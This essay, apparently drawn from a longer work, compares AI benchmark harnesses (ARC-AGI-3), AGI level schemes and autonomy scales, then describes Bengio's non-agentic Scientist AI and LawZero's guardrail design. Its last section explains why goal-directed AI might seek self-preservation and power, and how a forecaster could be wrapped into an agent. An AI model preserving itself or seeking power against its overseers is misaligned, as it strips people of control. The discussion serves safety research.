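ARC Prize ran the next comparison itself, on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the model provider's own features for managing context, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows ARC Prize's results from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest $100. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

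| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped a lot, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The adapter was also cheaper in every row.

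If "none" in the top row means that the model writes no private reasoning, the adapter has nothing to retain, yet the score still rises by more than 61 points. Compaction or some other difference between the two harnesses must then account for most of that increase. This makes it harder to say that Astra did better simply because it could remember its earlier thoughts.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but it found that once a model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. However, Astra cost about $342 per game at high effort with the adapter, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

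OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and mentions the changed settings in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two scores come from different tests. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings, so the harness can't have supplied the ability by itself. If one changes the model first, the new model adds 55 of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, and the adapter adds 37. There is no correct way to divide the credit, because the adapter's effect depends on the model, and changing the harness first would probably give a different split.

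### Which score is the fairer one?

ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which provides all the information a player needs and is the same for every company. People at the test centre had no special preparation or tools either. The foundation also had evidence that harnesses can produce misleading scores. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. High scores of this kind may reflect the harness designers' work more than the model's ability.

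OpenAI argues that a test should match how a company trains and deploys its model. Its own models are trained to rely on their earlier reasoning, and they can do so in ChatGPT and Codex. By this argument, a harness that discards that reasoning tests the model in a setup that nobody uses.

The comparison with people supports OpenAI on this point, because human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next and didn't have to rely on a few written notes. The two settings also contain no advice about how to play, so the evidence from the Duke harness doesn't count against them.

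ARC Prize's best reply is that the model is free to write good notes. A doctor ending a shift can leave notes that let a colleague take over a patient, and one might expect a general system to do something similar. Astra did this fairly well. The compact shorthand it invented for the objects, rules and plans in each game was more precise than other models' notes. But writing for a reader with no memory is a different skill from learning a game. The 62.7% score depends on both skills, while the 99.9% score depends mostly on learning the game. ARC Prize now reports the two scores separately, which seems better than choosing one.

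Both figures are scores for a model with a harness. The harness has to turn the coloured grid into input, for example, and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) points out that this could be an image, a grid of symbols or a list of objects. The benchmark doesn't specify which. The Standard harness also reflects choices like this, but plainer ones.

The choices may also change over time. ARC Prize predicted in its April paper that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products, as they had already done with step-by-step reasoning. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a way for Codex to keep notes and search its earlier context, which is close to what the Duke researchers had been doing from outside.

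### When the model builds its own tools

The Duke team's later harness does much more than OpenAI's two settings. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary coding agent that can write and run programs. The harness logs every frame, move and result, and the agent searches the log with code whenever it needs to. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulation of the game, replayed all its past moves through it and compared the predictions with what had happened. It then corrected a rule it had got wrong.

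On the public games, the log improved the agents' scores by an average of 18 points. Fable 5 reached 97.4%, counting the better of two runs on each game. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2%, compared with 0.43% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness. The two sets of games differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. PRO-LONG also raised scores by up to 2.2 times on NetHack, a long dungeon game, so its benefits aren't limited to ARC-AGI-3.

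ARC Prize also ran Astra with PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The foundation regards results like these as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since human testers had no way to run code.

That is reasonable for comparisons with people, but it matters who made the tools. If an engineer writes a maze solver in advance, some of the ability comes from the engineer. If the model writes one after discovering that it is in a maze, the ability to invent the tool belongs to the model, even though the tool is outside the network. Tufa Labs, which won an early prize in the benchmark's competition with a small open model, told ARC Prize that tools made by its staff hurt the model's performance and that the model did better when it could improvise. Faisal (2026) reports in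 *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs later won the competition in December with 72.56%. The entry was built for this benchmark, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's.

### Where the agent ends

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent with the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". On this view, a model by itself is not an agent, and Astra with the adapter is a different agent from Astra with the Standard harness. But the formula doesn't specify whether the log, the summaries or the programs the model has written are parts of the agent or things it uses.

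| What one counts as the agent | What carries over between moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | Nothing, since its weights don't change during a game | No score, because it can't play without some harness |
| Model with Standard harness | The notes the model keeps | Astra: 62.7%, semi-private |
| Model with Provider Adapter | Retained reasoning and summaries | Astra: 99.9%, semi-private |
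| Model with PRO-LONG | A full log and the model's own programs | Fable 5: 97.4%, public, better of two runs |

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that facts about a system alone can't settle questions like this. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to reach them. To apply each condition, they argue, an observer must first make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the set of these choices a reference frame. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could be said to have that as its goal, unless one adds a principle that rules out such empty goals.

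Astra's weights stay the same throughout a game, so it always assigns the same next-token probabilities to the same input. By a strict standard, then, the network never adapts, though by a looser one it adapts constantly because its input changes with every move. Whether the network or the harness is the source of action also depends on which causes one counts, since the harness makes each move but the network writes the text that specifies it.

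The question of goals is easier to settle here. Abel and colleagues mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as having goals when doing so helps explain or predict its behavior. Assuming that Astra is trying to finish the level predicts its play very well. The running system therefore counts as an agent under almost any sensible choice of frame, and the disagreement is over whether the network alone does.

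The two scores do not prove frame-dependence, because ARC Prize ran two systems in which the model received different information, while Abel and colleagues' claim is about describing one system in different ways. A better test is to keep the 99.9% run fixed and change only the description. One person may count the summaries as the agent's memory and say that the agent remembered how the paint container worked. Another may count them as notes in its surroundings and say that the agent looked it up. The choice of boundary changes what gets the credit, but every move and the final score stay the same.

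Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they leave open whether some principle could pick out the right frame, and their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. For practical questions, the purpose often settles the choice. A company buying an agent should test the whole product. A researcher comparing two models should use the same harness for both. Someone assessing danger should try the most capable harness a user could plausibly attach, because a model that scores low with a poor harness may do much better with a good one. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43%, for example, would have been a very misleading guide to what it could do with a log and a way to run code.

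## OpenAI's five stages, tested on AlphaGo and Waymo

In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders showed employees a list of five stages for tracking the company's progress towards AGI. Agents come third, after chatbots and "reasoners", so the list is an AI developer's version of the single progression. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without human drivers. These two systems are a good test of the list because they act in pursuit of a goal but didn't start out as chatbots.

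### The five stages

Bloomberg first reported the stages and reproduced an OpenAI document that describes each in one line. The descriptions below follow Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, and the last two columns apply them to AlphaGo and Waymo.

| Stage | Description | AlphaGo | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Conversational language | No | No |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Only in Go | Only in driving |
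| 3. Agents | Can take actions | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Innovators | Can aid in invention | Arguably: professionals studied its new moves | No |
| 5. Organizations | Can do an organization's work | No | No |

Both systems meet the description of stage 3 without meeting that of stage 1.

The one-line descriptions also omit a lot. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes a reasoner as able to do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. The Edge Singapore, which reprinted Bloomberg's report, adds that an agent can spend several days taking actions for its user. That is much more demanding than the short description, which requires only that a system can take actions. The ReAct experiments of 2022 met the short description, but the leading products of 2024 were far from meeting the long one. Recent models may be close to it, with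 time horizons of about a working week of human time.

In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders placed the company at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. Quartz reported that they planned to share the levels with investors and other outsiders. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes a public post from 23 July in which OpenAI called the levels a work in progress and promised to share more soon.

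Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2024 that the company had clearly reached level 2 with o1, its first reasoning model. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and that for each of the five levels, one could find people who would call it AGI.

### Does each stage need the one before?

TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale for measuring how smart their AI models* argues that the five stages are useful in practice because any developer needs milestones, and other companies could measure their models against the same ones.

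OpenAI's later products also roughly followed the order of the stages. The company released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024, the browser-using agent Operator in January 2025 and the coding agent Codex in May 2025. A plausible reason is that more reliable reasoning at each step makes longer tasks possible.

Goldman noticed that the list didn't mention AGI, which could have been level 4, level 5 or a future level 6. She suggested that the vagueness might suit OpenAI, because its board decided when the company had reached AGI, and its agreement with Microsoft at the time covered only pre-AGI technology. Axios worried that AI companies were moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another", since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as AGI.

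David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI risk, had two further objections. The first, which is mostly about the label, was that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although Bloomberg had presented them as steps towards human-level AI. An AI that replaces a whole organization sounds like what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, which outperforms people by combining many smaller intelligences. Manheim allowed that OpenAI might mean an AI only as capable as an ordinary organization.

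His more serious objection concerns the order of the stages. Manheim thinks the five descriptions are distinct applications or outcomes, and that a system could reach a later one without an earlier one. Many grocery stores and taxi companies employ no one with a doctorate, so doing an organization's work may not require a reasoner in OpenAI's sense. He also sees no reason why an AI would need to be able to work alone for days before it could invent something. DeepMind's AlphaFold supports his view, since biologists use its predictions when they design drugs. It can therefore aid in invention, even though it can't hold a conversation or carry out a plan.

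Bloomberg compared the stages to the levels of driving automation published by the engineering body SAE. Every SAE level describes how much of the driving a person still has to do, but each OpenAI stage describes something different: how people communicate with a system, how well it solves problems, how it operates, what it helps to produce and how much work it can take over. These won't necessarily improve in that order.

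### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

Eight months before OpenAI's list became public, a team at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that separates some of these properties. *Position*, usually called "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), grades performance and generality separately. The team included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel.

The team compared nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works, and should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. A system should qualify if it has the ability, even if nobody has deployed it. The test tasks should resemble tasks people value in real life, and the definition should include levels on the way to AGI as well as an end point.

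| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | At or slightly above an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
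| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles are relative to adults who have the relevant skill, so English writing is compared with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT could write short essays at level 2 but was still at level 1 in mathematics and factual accuracy, so the team called it "Emerging AGI". These ratings date from September 2023, and current models would do far better.

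Morris and colleagues did not build a test. They left open which tasks it should include and what share of them a system must pass. They expected that share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people have general intelligence without being good at everything.

Systems that differ in both performance and generality are hard to rank in a single order. AlphaGo was three levels above ChatGPT in performance, but it was narrow and ChatGPT was general, so which was more advanced depends on whether one cares more about depth or breadth. Morris and colleagues also thought that a car able to drive itself anywhere would probably be at level 4 or 5 but still be narrow.

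Members of the team have since moved further away from giving a single grade. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe a level as a floor of general ability, with spikes of higher ability above it. (This is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's Sam Altman.) They propose a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses, and an index of how uneven the profile is. For each task i, they calculate

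zᵢ = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation,

and limit extreme values, for example to between −3 and 3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these z-scores. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which gives 0.91. The newer model was therefore better at both tasks and more even. Two tasks are far too few to describe a whole model, and the team uses them only to illustrate the method. But the floor and the spikes can matter separately. A model with a modest floor might transform one industry long before it could do everything a person can.

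*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and Legg, proposes a profile of ten mental faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. One of them, "generation", includes producing text and speech as well as movements, computer actions and tool use. Planning comes under a different faculty, executive functions. In this scheme, writing a sentence and clicking a button belong to the same faculty, and acting is not a stage above generating.

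The comparison group has changed as well. Burnell and colleagues want to compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they are skilled at the task. A system could beat the median of that group at chemistry and still be well below the median chemist. So "50th percentile" can be a lower standard in the 2026 framework than in the 2023 one.

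### Autonomy as a design decision

Morris and colleagues left autonomy out of their table of levels because it depends partly on how people choose to use a system. Axios noted that neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's five levels mention autonomy, but the DeepMind paper has a separate scale for it. Autonomy scales are an old idea. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank created a ten-level one for controlling undersea machines remotely.

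The 2023 paper describes each level by the AI's role, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) uses the user's role.

| Level | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues, 2023) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Not included |
| 1 | Tool: automates small parts of a task | Operator: directs every action |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work when asked | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work |
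| 3 | Collaborator: works as an equal partner | Consultant: offers expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Expert: leads, with human guidance | Approver: decides on risky steps and helps after failures |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer: can monitor the agent or switch it off |

The levels don't match exactly, and "consultant" means the AI in one column and the user in the other. Morris and colleagues also reserve "agent" for full autonomy, a much stricter definition than developers usually use.

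In their account, greater ability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't require anyone to use them. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a learner may still have to drive by hand to get a licence. Waymo, for example, tested its cars for years with a safety driver behind the wheel. Removing the driver made the cars more autonomous, though their software could have stayed the same.

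Feng and colleagues go further and treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer could let even a weak agent run unsupervised. Their examples of level 5 are Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out research projects. Morris and colleagues had expected fully autonomous AI to become practical only with "Exceptional AGI" or superintelligence. But the two groups define full autonomy differently. Morris and colleagues assume a system that behaves safely without constant supervision and consults people when it should, while Feng and colleagues require only that the user can take part only by switching the system off.

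An agent's official level may also differ from its level in practice. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can stop approvals from becoming meaningless. If the ferry agent's owner approves every purchase without reading it, the agent is officially at level 4 but operates close to level 5.

Later frameworks have built on this separation. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives each agent one level for what it can do and another for what it may do. The first informs the second but does not determine it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also separates autonomy from an agent's reach, meaning the actions available to it and whether anyone can undo them. For example, buying a non-refundable ferry ticket cannot be undone, whether or not the owner approved the purchase.

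Autonomy depends on ability as well as permission, since taking the safety driver out of a car that can't drive well would be reckless. But if a company can raise or lower autonomy without changing the model, it is a poor way to define a stage of technical progress.

### Four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the "Levels of AGI" table allows only two options for generality. They grade generality from 0 to 5, along with autonomy, goal complexity and efficacy. They call the four ratings together an "agentic profile", which is meant to help regulators match safeguards to different kinds of agent.

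| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks, with a person ready to take over | One goal that needs a complex sequence of actions | A group of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | A goal divided into subgoals | Several domains that need different abilities |
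| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Can also create its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

Self-direction appears only at the top of the goal-complexity scale. A system can therefore reach level 4 on that scale, and even level 5 for autonomy, while pursuing goals that someone else set.

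Efficacy is how much a system can affect its environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel work it out from the size of the system's impact and the kind of environment it acts in. Their table amounts to a simple sum:

efficacy = impact + environment.

Impact scores 1 if minor, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. The environment adds 0 if it is simulated, 1 if the system affects the world through people, and 2 if the system acts physically. A system that can only observe gets 0 overall. A robot with a minor effect on a real room therefore gets 3 (1 + 2), the same as a program with complete control of a simulation (3 + 0). So even this one scale depends on a decision about how to weigh impact against environment.

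The environment categories also leave out live websites, where many current agents work. An agent that pays a bill through a bank's website isn't in a simulation, doesn't need a human intermediary and doesn't move any physical object.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
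| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores 3 for autonomy because it chose its own moves, while people started and ended the games and handled technical problems. It scores only 1 for efficacy because it couldn't change anything except a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 could help in many fields, but people had to start each task and check the answers. Claude could also control a browser and carry out long sequences of actions. Waymo's cars balance safety, speed and comfort without a driver, and their mistakes can injure people, but driving is their only task.

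A profile describes a system at a particular time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools or memory can change the profile while the underlying model stays the same, much as a different harness changed Astra's score.

### Which systems can be ranked

Some of these profiles can be compared without deciding which scale matters most. Profile x ranks above profile y if

xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every scale i, and xᵢ > yᵢ on at least one.

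Three of the six pairs among the four systems can be ranked. Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 because it is higher on three scales and equal on generality. Claude and Waymo both rank above AlphaGo.

The other three pairs cannot be ranked. AlphaGo is higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on every other scale. Waymo is higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every scale except generality, where it is lower. Compared with Claude, Waymo is higher on autonomy and efficacy, equal on goal complexity, and lower on generality.

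To put all four on one ladder, someone has to decide how much each scale counts. The table shows four possible rules.

| Rule | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the four ratings | 7 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Add them, counting generality three times | 9 | 16 | 19 | 18 |
| Add them, counting generality six times | 12 | 25 | 28 | 24 |
| Use the lowest rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

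Waymo ranks first under the first rule, second under the next and third when generality counts six times. Under the last rule, it ties with ChatGPT-3.5. A taxi company and an employer looking for a general office assistant could each reasonably choose a rule that suits them.

Another weakness of the three totals is that they add ordinal ratings. A 3 is higher than a 2, but nobody has shown that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, or that a step in autonomy equals one in generality. Adding the ratings assumes both, while the pairwise test uses only the order of the levels within each scale. Renumbering the levels of any scale as 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would therefore change the totals but leave the same three pairs unranked.

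The ratings are judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how to measure these properties. The comparison between AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 depends on a single level in AlphaGo's autonomy rating. During the match against Lee Sedol, a member of DeepMind's team placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, so a stricter judge might rate its autonomy 2. ChatGPT-3.5 would then rank above it, and four of the six pairs would have an order. ChatGPT-3.5's rating of 3 for goal complexity is also generous, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it couldn't break down sufficiently complex requests, but lowering the rating to 2 wouldn't change any of the six results.

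Waymo's two unranked pairs are more secure because they depend on a claim that is hard to dispute, that a system which translates, gives advice and writes code is more general than one that drives. One secure pair is enough to show that the four scales don't produce a single order.

A more serious objection is that, with enough scales, this kind of argument can make almost any two systems (or people) impossible to rank. If two systems differ on all of k unrelated scales, the chance that one of them is higher on all k is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. For four scales that is 1 in 8, and for ten it is 1 in 512. The choice of scales therefore needs a defence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales are reasonable for regulators, but they leave out performance. If performance were a fifth scale, AlphaGo's superhuman play might put it ahead of Claude on that scale, and then those two could not be ranked either.

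Three of the six pairs can be ranked, which is well above 1 in 8 and may mean some of these properties tend to rise together. But ties make ranking easier, and four hand-picked systems are very weak evidence for a general pattern.

OpenAI's ladder does rank the two chat systems in the expected order, with the one that uses tools on top. A defender could argue that the ladder describes one line of products, so it isn't a flaw that AlphaGo and Waymo don't fit. This is the best defence of the ladder, and it is largely right about the products.

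But that means dropping the claim that the stages describe AI in general, and the stages have problems even within that line. Claude with tools has the same generality rating as ChatGPT-3.5 but higher ratings for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, so by these ratings it is more of an agent without being more general. The order of the stages also varies between companies. If a reasoner is a model like o1, Anthropic released an agent before a reasoner. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, four months before it released its first model that could reason at length before answering.

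The profiles allow for a single highest level, because a system with 5 on every scale would rank at least as high as any other, whatever route its developers took. But the profiles are evidence against a single order among the systems below that level.

### Rebuilding the ladder with numbers

If the trouble is that someone has to weigh the scales, one response is to choose the weights openly. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, does this with ten scores between 0 and 1. They cover autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination with other agents, physical action, the accuracy of the system's predictions, and economic output. (The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much energy they use.) Chojecki combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean:

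C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W),

where each x is a score, each w is its weight and W is the sum of the weights. This penalises uneven systems. With two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. If any score with a positive weight is zero, the whole index is zero.

Chojecki's levels run from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, "Full AGI". To reach a level, a system must pass a separate threshold on most of the scores. The autonomy threshold rises from 0.6 at AAI-2 to 0.75 at AAI-3 and 0.90 at AAI-4, and the generality threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.90. AAI-2 also requires the system to improve itself in one domain for at least seven days in a row. In addition, it must keep at least 80% of its performance for a week while the software around it changes and nobody repairs it.

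This is much more precise than OpenAI's one-line descriptions, and a tester could show that a system had failed. But the precision depends on several choices. Self-revision has a default weight of 1.5, physical action 0.5 and everything else 1. Testers also decide what performance counts as 0 and as 1 on each scale. Most importantly, Chojecki builds self-improvement into the definition of AGI, so a system that did every human job perfectly but never revised itself would never reach AAI-2. The definition of AAI-1, which is for simple agents based on language models, sets self-revision at zero, so every AAI-1 system has an index of zero however capable it is. Only the thresholds separate these agents from the fixed scripts at AAI-0.

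*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) replaces the single index with a separate score for each family of tasks, based on the system's worst result in that family. To reach a level, a system must pass a threshold in every family. Like the "lowest rating" rule above, this makes it possible to rank systems by level again. Systems with very different strengths can share a level, because each is limited by its weakest area.

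*From AGI to ASI* (2026) does use a single number to define progress in AI, namely expected performance over all computable tasks or another very broad set. The original version comes from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who gave an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every computable environment μ, V is the reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for more, so the weights follow from a general principle instead of a regulator's or a company's priorities. In theory, any two agents can be ranked.

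No one can calculate K exactly, and its value depends partly on the programming language. The score also measures only ability, so a car would get the same result with or without a safety driver. And it depends mostly on breadth. Go and city driving are only two of infinitely many environments, and both are complicated, so becoming superhuman at Go or learning to drive through San Francisco would barely change an agent's score.

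## The Scientist AI proposal: can a system be general without acting?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI that has very broad knowledge but doesn't act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, and it would have no goals of its own.

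Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic AI for safety reasons. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running and gain power, because both help it achieve that goal. They argue that nobody yet knows how to specify goals that prevent this.

A finished Scientist AI would be general without being agentic, so AI would not have to become agentic before becoming general. Whether a Scientist AI would count as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires AGI to be highly autonomous, which would exclude the system however much it knew.

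### Theories and probabilities

The design has two parts. The world model takes observations and generates theories that could explain them, written as statements about causes and effects. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y given X by averaging over the theories.

The weight of each theory comes from Bayes' rule. For a theory T and data D,

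P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T),

where L(T) is the length of the theory in bits, P(D | T) is the probability that the theory gave to the data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a longer theory has to fit the data better to compete.

Suppose a ferry has been late several times this month. One theory, 10 bits long, is that the tides caused the delays, and another, 12 bits long, is that a worn engine did. (Real theories would be far longer.) The tide theory starts with four times the weight. If it gave this month's delays a probability of 0.1 and the engine theory gave them 0.6, the weights become 4 × 0.1 and 1 × 0.6, or 40% and 60%. If the tide theory then predicts a 20% chance of a delay tomorrow and the engine theory predicts 70%, the system's answer is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 50%. A system that adopted only the more probable theory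 would answer 70%. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this kind of overconfidence, especially when the question is whether an action is safe.

No computer could check every theory, so a neural network would approximate the calculation. More computing power should bring its estimates closer to the correct probabilities, but it could still miss a good theory that it never tried. Bengio and colleagues compare finding all the good theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter.

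The system could also help design experiments. It would favour those with the largest expected information gain, which is the current uncertainty about the theories minus the expected uncertainty after seeing the result. An experiment is useless if both ferry theories predict the same result. If an engine inspection would certainly find a fault under one theory and certainly find none under the other, it would remove all 0.97 bits of uncertainty between them. A second copy of the system would check that the proposed experiment was safe, and people would carry it out.

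The Scientist AI is partly generative because its world model writes theories, but its inference machine only returns numbers. If the inference machine worked, it would be a general system that is neither generative nor agentic, and a much better example of one than a text encoder.

### What makes it non-agentic

Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no goals and no affordances beyond returning probabilities.

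In the Scientist AI proposal, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures has no preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it has one if its training counts one class of picture twice as heavily as another. This definition is broad enough that a spam filter tuned to avoid blocking real mail would be slightly goal-directed, which few people would expect. A language model trained only to predict text would not be goal-directed, although a prompt can give it a goal to act out.

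The proposal has several safeguards against goals appearing by accident:

- Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a prediction for its effect on the world.
- Each consistent question has one correct probability, so the system can't choose among equally good answers to influence events.
- The system keeps no memory between questions.
- A question can specify that nobody will see the answer, so that an election forecast, for example, can't change the election it predicts.
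- The preference for short theories counts against hidden agendas. Ten extra bits of instructions would cut a theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024.

Bengio and colleagues say that the last point needs more research. They also acknowledge that a user could turn the whole system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and including the result in the next question. This is the agent loop again, with a forecaster in place of a chat model. "Non-agentic" therefore describes only the Scientist AI itself, since people could build agents with it. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but they don't think technical measures are enough without laws and treaties.

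### LawZero's work since 2025

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is LawZero's most detailed account of the Scientist AI design so far. In this design, a Predictor estimates probabilities, and an Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, for the Predictor to assess. Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, determines which answers to release.

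One new feature is "contextualization", which separates facts from claims in the training data. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so, and the Predictor would have to assess separately whether the product is safe. If someone writes "I don't want to die", the Predictor should learn to explain why a person would write that, whereas a model trained to imitate the sentence might acquire the wish to stay alive.

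The second is "consequence-invariant" training, which must not favour one Predictor over another because of the effects of people using their predictions. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast affects the direction. A Predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. But it could steer towards 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped, so the symmetry doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

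Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold compares the predicted risk of harm with the risk if it gave no answer. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing an answer raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.6, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it.

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous despite this guardrail:

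P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

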